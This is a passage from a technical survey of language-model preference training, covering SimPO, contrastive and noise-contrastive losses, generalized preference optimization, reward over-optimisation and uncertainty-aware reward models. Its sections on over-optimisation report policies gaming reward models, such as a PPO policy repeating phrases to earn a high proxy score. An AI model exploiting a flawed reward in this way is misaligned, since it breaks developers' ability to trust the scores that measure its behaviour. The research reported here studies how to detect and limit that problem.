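| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
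| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO scored highest in every column, while IPO, KTO, ORPO and contrastive preference optimization all did worse than DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned the settings of every method, but they also developed SimPO. They did not compare it with PPO. In later, more independent comparisons, the ranking of these losses depends on the task and the tuning.

Most of SimPO's gain depended on averaging over tokens. Without it, the Mistral Base win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting the margin to zero reduced the win rate to 16.8%, still above DPO's 15.1%. Larger margins kept improving the ranking of held-out pairs, but beyond some point they made the generated answers worse.

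Removing the reference policy cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. The memory saving disappears if developers compute DPO's reference probabilities in advance. The best-known SimPO model, built on Gemma-2-9B with a stronger model ranking its training data, had a 72.4% win rate on the same benchmark. In September 2024, it ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between answers.

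### Contrastive preference optimization and contrastive preference learning

Two methods from this period, CPO and CPL, have similar names but address different problems. Xu and colleagues introduced CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). According to *InPars+* (2025), a paper on search systems, their motivation was that supervised fine-tuning limits a model to the quality of the human reference translations and teaches it to copy their errors. Xu and colleagues therefore compared three translations of each sentence: the human reference, one from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and one from the model in training. They used an automatic quality measure that does not rely on the human reference to label translations as preferred or dispreferred, so the human reference could be dispreferred.

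Their loss, as Meng and colleagues write it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

CPO's loss is DPO's with a uniform distribution in place of the reference policy, plus a fine-tuning term. In the example, the policy starts with B more probable than C, so at β = 1 the first term begins at 0.92 instead of DPO's 0.69. If 73% of labels favour C, that term is lowest when C is 2.7 times as probable as B, compared with 1.81 times under DPO. The policy's relative probabilities then match people's preferences, whereas under DPO the reference policy shifts them towards B. CPO's first term uses the log-probability of the whole response, while SimPO uses the average per token. In Meng and colleagues' tests, CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

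Contrastive preference learning (CPL) comes from work on robots and other agents that take many actions in sequence. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person comparing two clips of behavior prefers the one with more total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning its actions are closer to the best available ones. Suppose one robot starts next to its goal and wanders away, while another starts far from its goal and walks straight towards it. Neither collects a reward during the clip, so regret can explain why a person prefers the second, but total reward cannot. The paper reports that the regret model described a set of human choices better and led to better policies.

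Hejna and colleagues, in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), turned this into a direct method. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) explains that the negative of regret equals the discounted sum of the actions' *advantages*, where an advantage is the value of an action compared with what the optimal policy would expect to obtain. In a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness, known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the advantage of action a in state s equals α log π*(a|s), where α sets the value of randomness. Putting the trainable policy in place of the optimal one gives a loss on two clips:

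$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right)$$

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected clips, and γ here discounts later actions. The method needs no reward function or reinforcement learning. If the actions are tokens and γ = 1, each sum is α times the log-probability of a whole response, and the loss becomes the first term of CPO. The two methods can therefore use the same contrastive formula for a language model, but Hejna and colleagues derive it from regret and Xu and colleagues from DPO.

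### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical method, offers a second way to arrive at DPO. It compares data with artificial noise, whereas the losses so far compare one response with another. Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced it in 2010 to fit models whose normalising constant, like Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy, is too hard to compute. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) describes the basic idea as learning by comparison, which means training a classifier to tell real data from samples drawn from a known noise distribution.

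If the mixture contains equal amounts of both, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sample x came from the data:

$$P(\text{data}\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{noise}}(x)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{noise}}(x)}\right)$$

A perfect classifier must learn the ratio of the data density to the noise density. Since the noise density is known, multiplying it by this ratio gives the data density.

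To illustrate this with counts in the three-response example, suppose we take 1,000 responses from the optimal policy calculated earlier as data and 1,000 from the reference policy as noise.

| Response | From the optimal policy | From the reference policy | Share that is data | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 179 | 500 | 0.26 | −1.03 |
| B | 292 | 300 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| C | 529 | 200 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

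The last column contains the implicit rewards that DPO learns at β = 1. A classifier can learn them from the samples without computing the normalising constant Z(x). *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) notes that the model can learn the constant as an extra parameter.

*Variational Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2018) cites Gutmann and Hyvärinen, who proved that the estimate converges to the correct value as data accumulate and found that its accuracy approaches that of maximum likelihood as the number of noise samples per data point grows. The choice of noise affects how much data the method needs. If the noise is very different from the data, a classifier can separate them by crude features and learns little about finer differences.

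### InfoNCA and NCA

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, applied this idea to responses with numerical scores. Preference training usually reduces such data to pairs, typically by keeping the best response and one other, which discards the remaining responses and how much the scores differed.

Their first method, InfoNCA, starts from a variant of noise-contrastive estimation called InfoNCE. Imagine K responses to a prompt, of which one came from the optimal policy and the rest from the reference policy. Given only their rewards r_i, the probability w_i that response i is the one from the optimal policy is exp(r_i/α) divided by the sum of this quantity over all K. Here α is the strength of the KL penalty in the objective. InfoNCA trains the policy's implicit rewards, r̂ = β log(π/π_ref), to predict these probabilities:

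$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_i w_i\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 1, their targets are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If only B and C are available, the targets are 0.27 and 0.73. The scores show how strongly C is preferred to B, which a single label does not show, so training stops at an implicit-reward gap of 1 even though the pair appears only once in the dataset.

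DPO is the case with two responses and α approaching zero. As α shrinks, the target for the better response approaches 1 and the target for the worse approaches 0, whatever the difference between their scores, so the loss becomes −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l). In this derivation, a DPO label means that the chosen response is infinitely better than the rejected one. Azar and colleagues had already identified this problem in a different way.

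InfoNCA and DPO depend only on differences between implicit rewards, so both can lower the chosen response's probability as long as the rejected response's falls further. Chen and colleagues' second method, NCA (noise contrastive alignment), removes this freedom by classifying each response separately. The classifier estimates whether one response came from the optimal policy or the reference policy. Nobody can sample from the optimal policy before training, so NCA takes the available responses and uses w_i to give those with higher rewards more weight as examples of it:

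$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_i w_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_i\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)$$

The first term raises the implicit reward and the second lowers it. For a plain comparison, with two responses and α approaching zero, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

The two terms for the chosen response balance when its implicit reward r̂_w is log 2 ≈ 0.69. With β = 1, the chosen response is then twice as probable as under the reference policy. If its reward falls below this value, training pushes it back up, regardless of what happens to the rejected response.

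For instance, implicit rewards of 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one have a gap of 2, as do rewards of −3 and −5. DPO's loss is 0.127 in both cases. NCA's loss is 1.13 in the first case and 3.08 in the second, where the chosen response has become much less probable. NCA doesn't penalize a similar drop in the rejected response's probability, because only the loss term that lowers probability applies to that response.

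The derivation assumes that the reference policy generated all the responses, which is usually untrue of public datasets. It also estimates the normalising constant from only K responses, so the estimate improves as K increases.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, using data with four scored responses per prompt. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, InfoNCA scored 7.63, NCA 7.52 and DPO 7.34. In direct comparisons with the DPO model, InfoNCA won 56.9% and NCA 59.4%. However, a version of DPO that used three pairs per prompt won 58.1%, so much of the advantage may come from using more responses rather than from the new losses. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, does not distinguish well between methods. Chen and colleagues also report that NCA was significantly better than DPO at mathematics and coding with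 ordinary pairwise data, where InfoNCA is the same as DPO.

### ΨPO and generalized preference optimization

ΨPO is one attempt to describe many preference methods with a single formula. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is another, and it covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. The two are easy to confuse because both cover DPO and IPO and share several authors, but they generalise different things.

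In ΨPO, the function Ψ acts on the probability that people prefer one response to another. Changing Ψ changes what the ideal policy should maximise, even with unlimited data. It does not automatically supply a loss for training on individual comparisons, and Azar and colleagues derived their new one only for the identity function. In generalized preference optimization (GPO), a convex function f acts on the gap h between the policy's log-ratios for the chosen and rejected responses:

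$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta h)\big]$$

The logistic loss f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) gives DPO, the squared loss (z − ½)² gives IPO up to a constant factor, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) gives a form of SLiC with a reference policy. The next table shows the value at which the scaled gap βh settles for one pair, depending on how many labels favour the same response.

| Share of labels favouring C | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
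|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 | 1 or more |

With the logistic loss, the fitted margin between two responses reflects the strength of the preference and has no limit when labels are unanimous. With the squared loss, the margin also reflects strength but stays within a fixed range, and with the hinge loss it reflects only which response the majority prefers. Tang and colleagues argue that offline methods regularise the policy through the shape of the loss function f, and that this differs from the KL penalty in reward-model RLHF. The KL penalty is computed on the policy's own samples, so it covers any response the policy might write, while f acts only on the responses in the dataset.

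*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that the online version of IPO, which compares fresh samples from the policy, is equivalent to Nash-MD. Nash-MD is an algorithm that treats preference training as a game between policies and seeks one that no other policy can beat on average.

The final table compares the methods' requirements in their standard forms.

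| Method | Data needed | Reference policy | Preference assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Bradley–Terry, with one reward per response |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | None beyond a preference probability for each pair |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | Value follows a logistic curve around a reference point |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Logistic in the difference between log-odds per token |
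| SimPO | Pairs | No | Bradley–Terry on average log-probability, with a margin |
| Contrastive preference optimization | Pairs | No | Bradley–Terry on total log-probability |
| Contrastive preference learning | Pairs of action sequences | No | Bradley–Terry on regret instead of reward |
| InfoNCA | Two or more scored responses, or pairs | Yes | Scores are the rewards to maximise; only differences matter |
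| NCA | Two or more scored responses, or pairs | Yes | Scores are the rewards to maximise; each response has an absolute target |

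## Reward models that report their own uncertainty, 2023 to 2026

While some researchers replaced the reward model with contrastive losses, others kept it and tried to make it indicate where its scores are unreliable. They mainly wanted to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because it takes many labels at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels.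 They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is approximately log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

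In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β (not the strength of the KL penalty) sets how fast the improvement disappears. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at a gain of 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, or n is about 1,400. The gain would fall to zero at a divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

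Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. One pass over four times as much data improved results, whereas four passes over the same data did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

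In these experiments, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked like stopping PPO early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The simplest explanation for over-optimisation is that a proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise, so choosing high proxy scores partly favours responses with positive noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response whose proxy score is 3 above average has an expected gold score only 1.5 above average. This model explains why gold scores rise less than proxy scores but not why they fall, because a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The errors must therefore have some other structure. Subtracting the same uncertainty from every score would leave the ranking unchanged,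 so to improve the ranking, an uncertainty estimate must be larger for the responses that the proxy overrates.

More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

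$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Their explanation is that optimisation resembles picking the largest of many draws from a normal distribution. The expected size of the largest draw grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √log M by only 12%. The formula also implies that developers should increase the KL budget in proportion to log M, since a larger budget adds risk without adding gain.

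The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, but they tested it with best-of-n and a direct reweighting of responses, not PPO. Their theory also treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so it only crudely represents how a reward model generalises to similar responses. Over-optimisation also occurs in direct methods such as DPO.

### Ensembles

Christiano and colleagues had already trained several reward networks in 2017 and used their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used an ensemble to change the reward itself. They compared three ways to combine the members' scores:

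- the mean
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance between members, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

Suppose three members of a reward model ensemble score response P at 5, 1.5 and 1, and all three score response Q at 2. The mean favours P, 2.5 to 2, because one member's high score outweighs the other two. The lowest score favours Q, 2 to 1. Uncertainty weighting subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. Q's score stays at 2 because its variance is zero. P's variance is 3.17, so its score is 0.92 at λ = 0.5, which is below Q's, and 2.18 at λ = 0.1, which is above it.

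Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models works unless every member overrates the response. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) report that Coste and colleagues reduced over-optimisation with ensembles in a gold-model experiment. They also report that Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that a policy could over-optimise all the members at once, even when the members came from separate pre-training runs. Eisenstein and colleagues state their conclusion in their paper's subtitle, *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

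Pre-training each member separately also takes a lot of compute, so the members usually share a base model and differ only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured how much such members disagree. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores, on a scale of 1 to 20, for the response pairs in RewardBench.

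| RewardBench category | Variance of the chosen response's score | Variance of the gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat, hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on this scale. But much of the variance arises because some members score both responses higher than others do, which does not affect the preference between them. On reasoning, the members' scores for each response vary widely, while the gap between the two scores hardly varies. The variance of a single score can therefore greatly exaggerate the uncertainty about which response is better, but most of the methods below use it.

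### The Laplace approximation on low-rank adapters

Yang and colleagues obtained a measure of uncertainty from a single trained model. They used the Laplace approximation, as Chu and Ghahramani had, but applied it to a network's weights instead of the scores. They kept the number of weights manageable with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by keeping each pre-trained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adding a trainable correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but if B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have only 65,536.

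Their method, Laplace-LoRA, gets from trained weights to a mean and a variance in four steps:

1. Train the LoRA weights on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The result is the most probable set of weights, θ_MAP.
2. Measure the curvature of the log-posterior at θ_MAP and invert it to get a covariance matrix Σ. Weights that the comparisons determine well get a small variance, while weights that the comparisons say nothing about keep the variance of the prior.
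3. For a new prompt and response, compute the gradient g, which records how much the reward would change with a small change in each weight.
4. Treat the reward as a linear function of the weights near θ_MAP. Its distribution is then Gaussian, with the ordinary reward score as its mean and the following variance:

$$\Lambda(x,y) = g^{\top}\,\Sigma\, g$$

Suppose there were only two LoRA weights, with posterior variances of 0.04 and 1 and no correlation. The comparisons have determined the first weight well but left the second at its prior variance. If a response's gradient is (1.4, 0.1), its reward depends mostly on the first weight. The reward's variance is 1.4² × 0.04 + 0.1² × 1 ≈ 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3. A response with gradient (0.5, 1.5) depends mostly on the second weight, and its standard deviation is 1.5. The method should therefore give a high variance to responses unlike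 those in the training data.

### Penalised scores and softened probabilities

Yang and colleagues subtract k times either the standard deviation or the variance from the mean score. Suppose the less certain response in the example has a mean of 2.0 and the more certain one has a mean of 1.6. An ordinary reward model would rank the first higher. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.5 and 1.3, which reverses the order, as would subtracting any multiple above one third. Subtracting one variance instead gives −0.25 and 1.51, a wider gap.

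Bayes' rule does not require this penalty. Someone who wants the highest expected reward and trusts the posterior should choose the response with the mean of 2.0, however uncertain it is. The penalty makes sense for a developer who cares more about avoiding bad responses than finding slightly better ones, or who suspects that optimisation will favour responses whose scores are too high. The comparisons do not determine k, so the developer has to choose it.

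A posterior can also soften the predicted probability of a preference, as it does in Gaussian-process preference learning. With the logistic function, a standard approximation for an estimated gap m with variance v is

$$P(a \succ b) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

where π is the number 3.14. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 if it is certain and about 0.78 if its variance is 4. Softening never reverses a preference, since any positive gap still gives a probability above 0.5. It therefore cannot stop best-of-n from choosing an overrated response over a better one, but it does make the stated confidence more realistic, which is useful for deciding which comparisons to collect next.

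### Results with Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues tested penalised scores in a small version of the gold-model experiment. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model trained on human preferences. The proxy had 70 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, enough to study best-of-n sampling up to a KL divergence of about 8.4.

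With the ordinary proxy, the gold score fell once n became large. Both penalties did considerably better than the ordinary proxy, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low KL divergence. An ensemble without Laplace-LoRA also did significantly better than the single proxy, and adding Laplace-LoRA to every member improved the results further. The paper shows these gains only as curves.

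Best-of-n is a fairly mild test, because every response comes from the original policy. PPO can move the policy towards text that the original would almost never produce. In one PPO run described by Yang and colleagues, the policy answered a question about a charitable company by repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored the answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9. In their conclusion, they claim that Laplace-LoRA also gives the highest gold reward in RLHF without a KL penalty, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

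### Variance-aware policy optimisation

Uncertainty can also change how far the policy may move. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward, so that PPO pays more for raising the probability of a response with an uncertain score. They give the optimal policy as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right)$$

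In the three-response example, an ordinary KL penalty gives C a probability of 0.53. If C's reward has a variance of 4 and the other rewards have a variance of 1, this formula gives C a probability of 0.20, the same as the reference policy does.

However, the formula cannot be right in general. Subtracting 3 from every reward should not change the best policy, but it raises C's probability under the formula from 0.20 to 0.70. Dividing a negative reward by a large variance brings it closer to zero, so greater uncertainty becomes an advantage.

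The October 2026 version of *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, by the same three researchers, avoids this problem with a method called risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO). RAPO subtracts a weighted average of the rewards for each prompt before dividing by the variance:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)}$$

Here c_x is the average of the rewards, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. In the example c_x is 0.67, and A, B and C get scores of −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. C has a higher reward than B, but its uncertainty lowers its score to the same value as B's. Adding a constant to all the rewards no longer changes the scores.

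Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the probability that training makes the policy worse than the reference policy under the true reward. They prove that weighting the permitted change by the covariance of the reward errors minimises this risk when steps are small and the errors are Gaussian. RAPO approximates that solution because the exact version is impractical for long texts.

The test of RAPO used an ensemble of twenty 1-billion-parameter reward models and a separate gold model. The table shows how often the trained policy was worse than the reference policy. A larger radius lets the policy move further from the reference policy. "Variance penalty" is the uncertainty-weighted score of Coste and colleagues with λ = 0.1, their best setting.

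| Policy and method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance penalty | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance penalty | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

The variance penalty, the most common way of using an ensemble, made almost no difference. A larger λ might have helped, although in the researchers' simulations without language models, λ = 1 usually increased the risk further. RAPO did much better on Qwen2.5-7B and modestly better on Pythia-1.4B. These figures measure how often a policy got worse, so they do not show how much quality RAPO gains or loses when training goes well.

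RAPO also treats the errors in different responses' scores as unrelated. The researchers' measurements suggest that they are related, since on reasoning tasks the variance across the ten reward models was about fifty times as large for single scores as for the gaps between scores. RAPO would treat such a gap as uncertain even though it varies little across the reward models.

### VRM

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, changed the design of the reward model instead. Their variational reward model assumes that a judge first decides how much each objective, such as honesty or helpfulness, matters for the prompt, and then assesses the response. It represents these steps with two sets of hidden variables. The objective weights w depend on the prompt and follow a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of positive numbers that sum to 1. The features z depend on the prompt and the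 response and follow a Gaussian distribution. Another network turns w and z into a score, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores of two responses into a preference probability.

Training uses variational inference. It raises the probability of the recorded preferences while penalising the KL divergence of each hidden variable's distribution from a fixed prior. An extra loss term ties w to GPT-4's ratings of the UltraFeedback responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

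VRM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model in all four RewardBench categories. The largest gain was on safety, from 76.7% to 85.4%, and the smallest was on hard chat questions, from 93.0% to 94.2%. The next table shows GPT-4o's comparisons of policies that Liu and colleagues trained with PPO.

| Policy and benchmark | PPO | PPO with VRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 39.8% | 50.4% |
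| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 48.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 55.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 71.9% | 82.0% |

The extra GPT-4 ratings do not seem to explain the improvement, because removing them hardly changed the reward model's accuracy. The main results measure accuracy and the quality of the final policy, but not whether VRM's distributions are wider where its scores are wrong, or whether VRM delays over-optimisation against a gold model.

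Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on VRM's error rate and argue that a large training set makes it tight. The bound contains a sum of KL divergences over all N training examples, divided by 2N − 1. If the average divergence stays the same, this term approaches half of that average, rather than zero, as N grows, so more data alone does not make the bound tight.

### Ordinal probabilistic rewards

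*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM) reads these from the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens "1" to "9", so it needs no new output layer. Its loss maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

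$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s\mid x,y_w)\sum_{t<s} p(t\mid x,y_l)$$

If the chosen response has a 50% chance of a 4 and a 50% chance of an 8, and the rejected one is certain to get a 6, the probability that the chosen response wins is 0.5. Both have a mean of 6, so a single score would not distinguish the divisive response from the mediocre one. The formula counts a tie as a win for neither side, so two responses that are both certain to get a 6 each have zero probability of winning.

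The loss is lowest when every chosen response gets a 9 and every rejected one gets a 1. Like DPO's loss, it therefore pushes towards an extreme when labels are unanimous, but the 1-to-9 scale limits how far the scores can go. A second version of the method also labels individual responses as "good" (tied to ratings of 7 to 9), "normal" (4 to 6) or "bad" (1 to 3).

The cleanest comparison between OPRM and a Bradley–Terry model uses the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and changes only the loss. Switching from the OPRM loss to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. In a separate test on role-playing conversations, models trained on mixed data scored 66.3% with the Bradley–Terry loss, 67.9% with a margin added to that loss, and 68.1% with OPRM. Adding the quality labels raised OPRM's score to 70.2%, so the labels helped more than predicting a distribution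 did.

The paper also measures calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It was 26.7% for the original Qwen model, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% with the quality labels. But the original model had no reward training, so these figures do not show that OPRM is better calibrated than a trained Bradley–Terry model.

### Which methods are Bayesian

A Bayesian reward model needs a prior over what people prefer and a posterior that narrows as comparisons accumulate, but several of these methods only estimate or predict a spread of scores.

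| Method | Prior | What the spread represents |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | None stated | Differences between training runs |
| Laplace-LoRA | Gaussian, over LoRA weights | How well the comparisons determine each score |
| RAPO | None | Variance between ensemble members |
| VRM | Dirichlet and Gaussian, over hidden variables | Possible objectives and features for one prompt and response |
| OPRM | None | Possible ratings of one response |

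Laplace-LoRA is the most clearly Bayesian of these methods. It has an explicit prior, and more comparisons narrow its posterior. But it approximates that posterior with a Gaussian around one set of weights, which ignores very different sets that might fit the data equally well. Ensembles can find such alternatives, and their members tend to agree where data are plentiful, so they behave somewhat like samples from a posterior. However, the members are not guaranteed to appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

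VRM uses Bayesian methods to infer posterior distributions over the objectives and features behind each judgement, but it keeps a single best estimate of its network weights. More comparisons improve that estimate without necessarily narrowing the distributions. OPRM, like distributional preference learning, predicts a spread of rewards that may reflect disagreement between people or a lack of data, and the spread alone is not enough to tell which.

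### Errors that members share

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models measures only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose each of five members has an error with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the members share a base model and training data. The error of their average score then has a standard deviation of about 1.37. The standard deviation across the members' scores is typically only 0.67, because the shared part of the error shifts all the scores equally.

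Yang and colleagues assume independent errors when they combine Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble. In this example, that assumption would also give 0.67 for the average, about half the true figure. According to Yang and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues (2024) criticised ordinary LoRA ensembles because their members are too alike, and added a term to the training loss to make them more diverse. This reduces the correlation, but every member still depends on the same pre-trained weights.

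A single Laplace-LoRA model has a related weakness, because its posterior covers only the LoRA weights and treats the base model as certain. If the base model represents a correct proof and a subtly wrong one in almost the same way, their gradients will also be almost the same. The method will then report similar variance for both, so the variance won't reveal the error.

Bias in the comparisons is even harder to detect. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers regardless of quality, every ensemble member will learn to reward length, and a posterior will concentrate on that preference as the data grow. Gold-model experiments cannot reveal this failure because they treat the gold model's preferences as correct, including any preference for length it learned from people.

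## Controlled comparisons with reward-model RLHF, 2024 to 2026

The papers that introduce a method seldom test it against a strong PPO system. The PPO baselines in the original DPO experiments may have been weak, and d-PM's reinforcement-learning baseline scored worse than the model it started from. From 2024, other researchers ran controlled comparisons, in which every method starts from the same model and data. These comparisons never fully control for data, because methods that sample new responses during training also learn from those responses.

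### DPO against a tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, noted that DPO models often led academic benchmarks even though successful products such as ChatGPT used PPO. They suspected that researchers were implementing PPO badly, so they began with an ordinary PPO system with a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one after another.

An advantage is the amount by which a response did better than the value function predicted. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that the size of an update does not depend on the scale of the rewards. Larger batches average each update over more samples. Updating the reference policy as a moving average of the policy's weights lets it slowly follow the policy instead of staying fixed.

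The table shows the effect on a dialogue task and two sets of programming problems. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue. The APPS columns give the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved, and the CodeContest column gives the same measure for 1,000 programs.

| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
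| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
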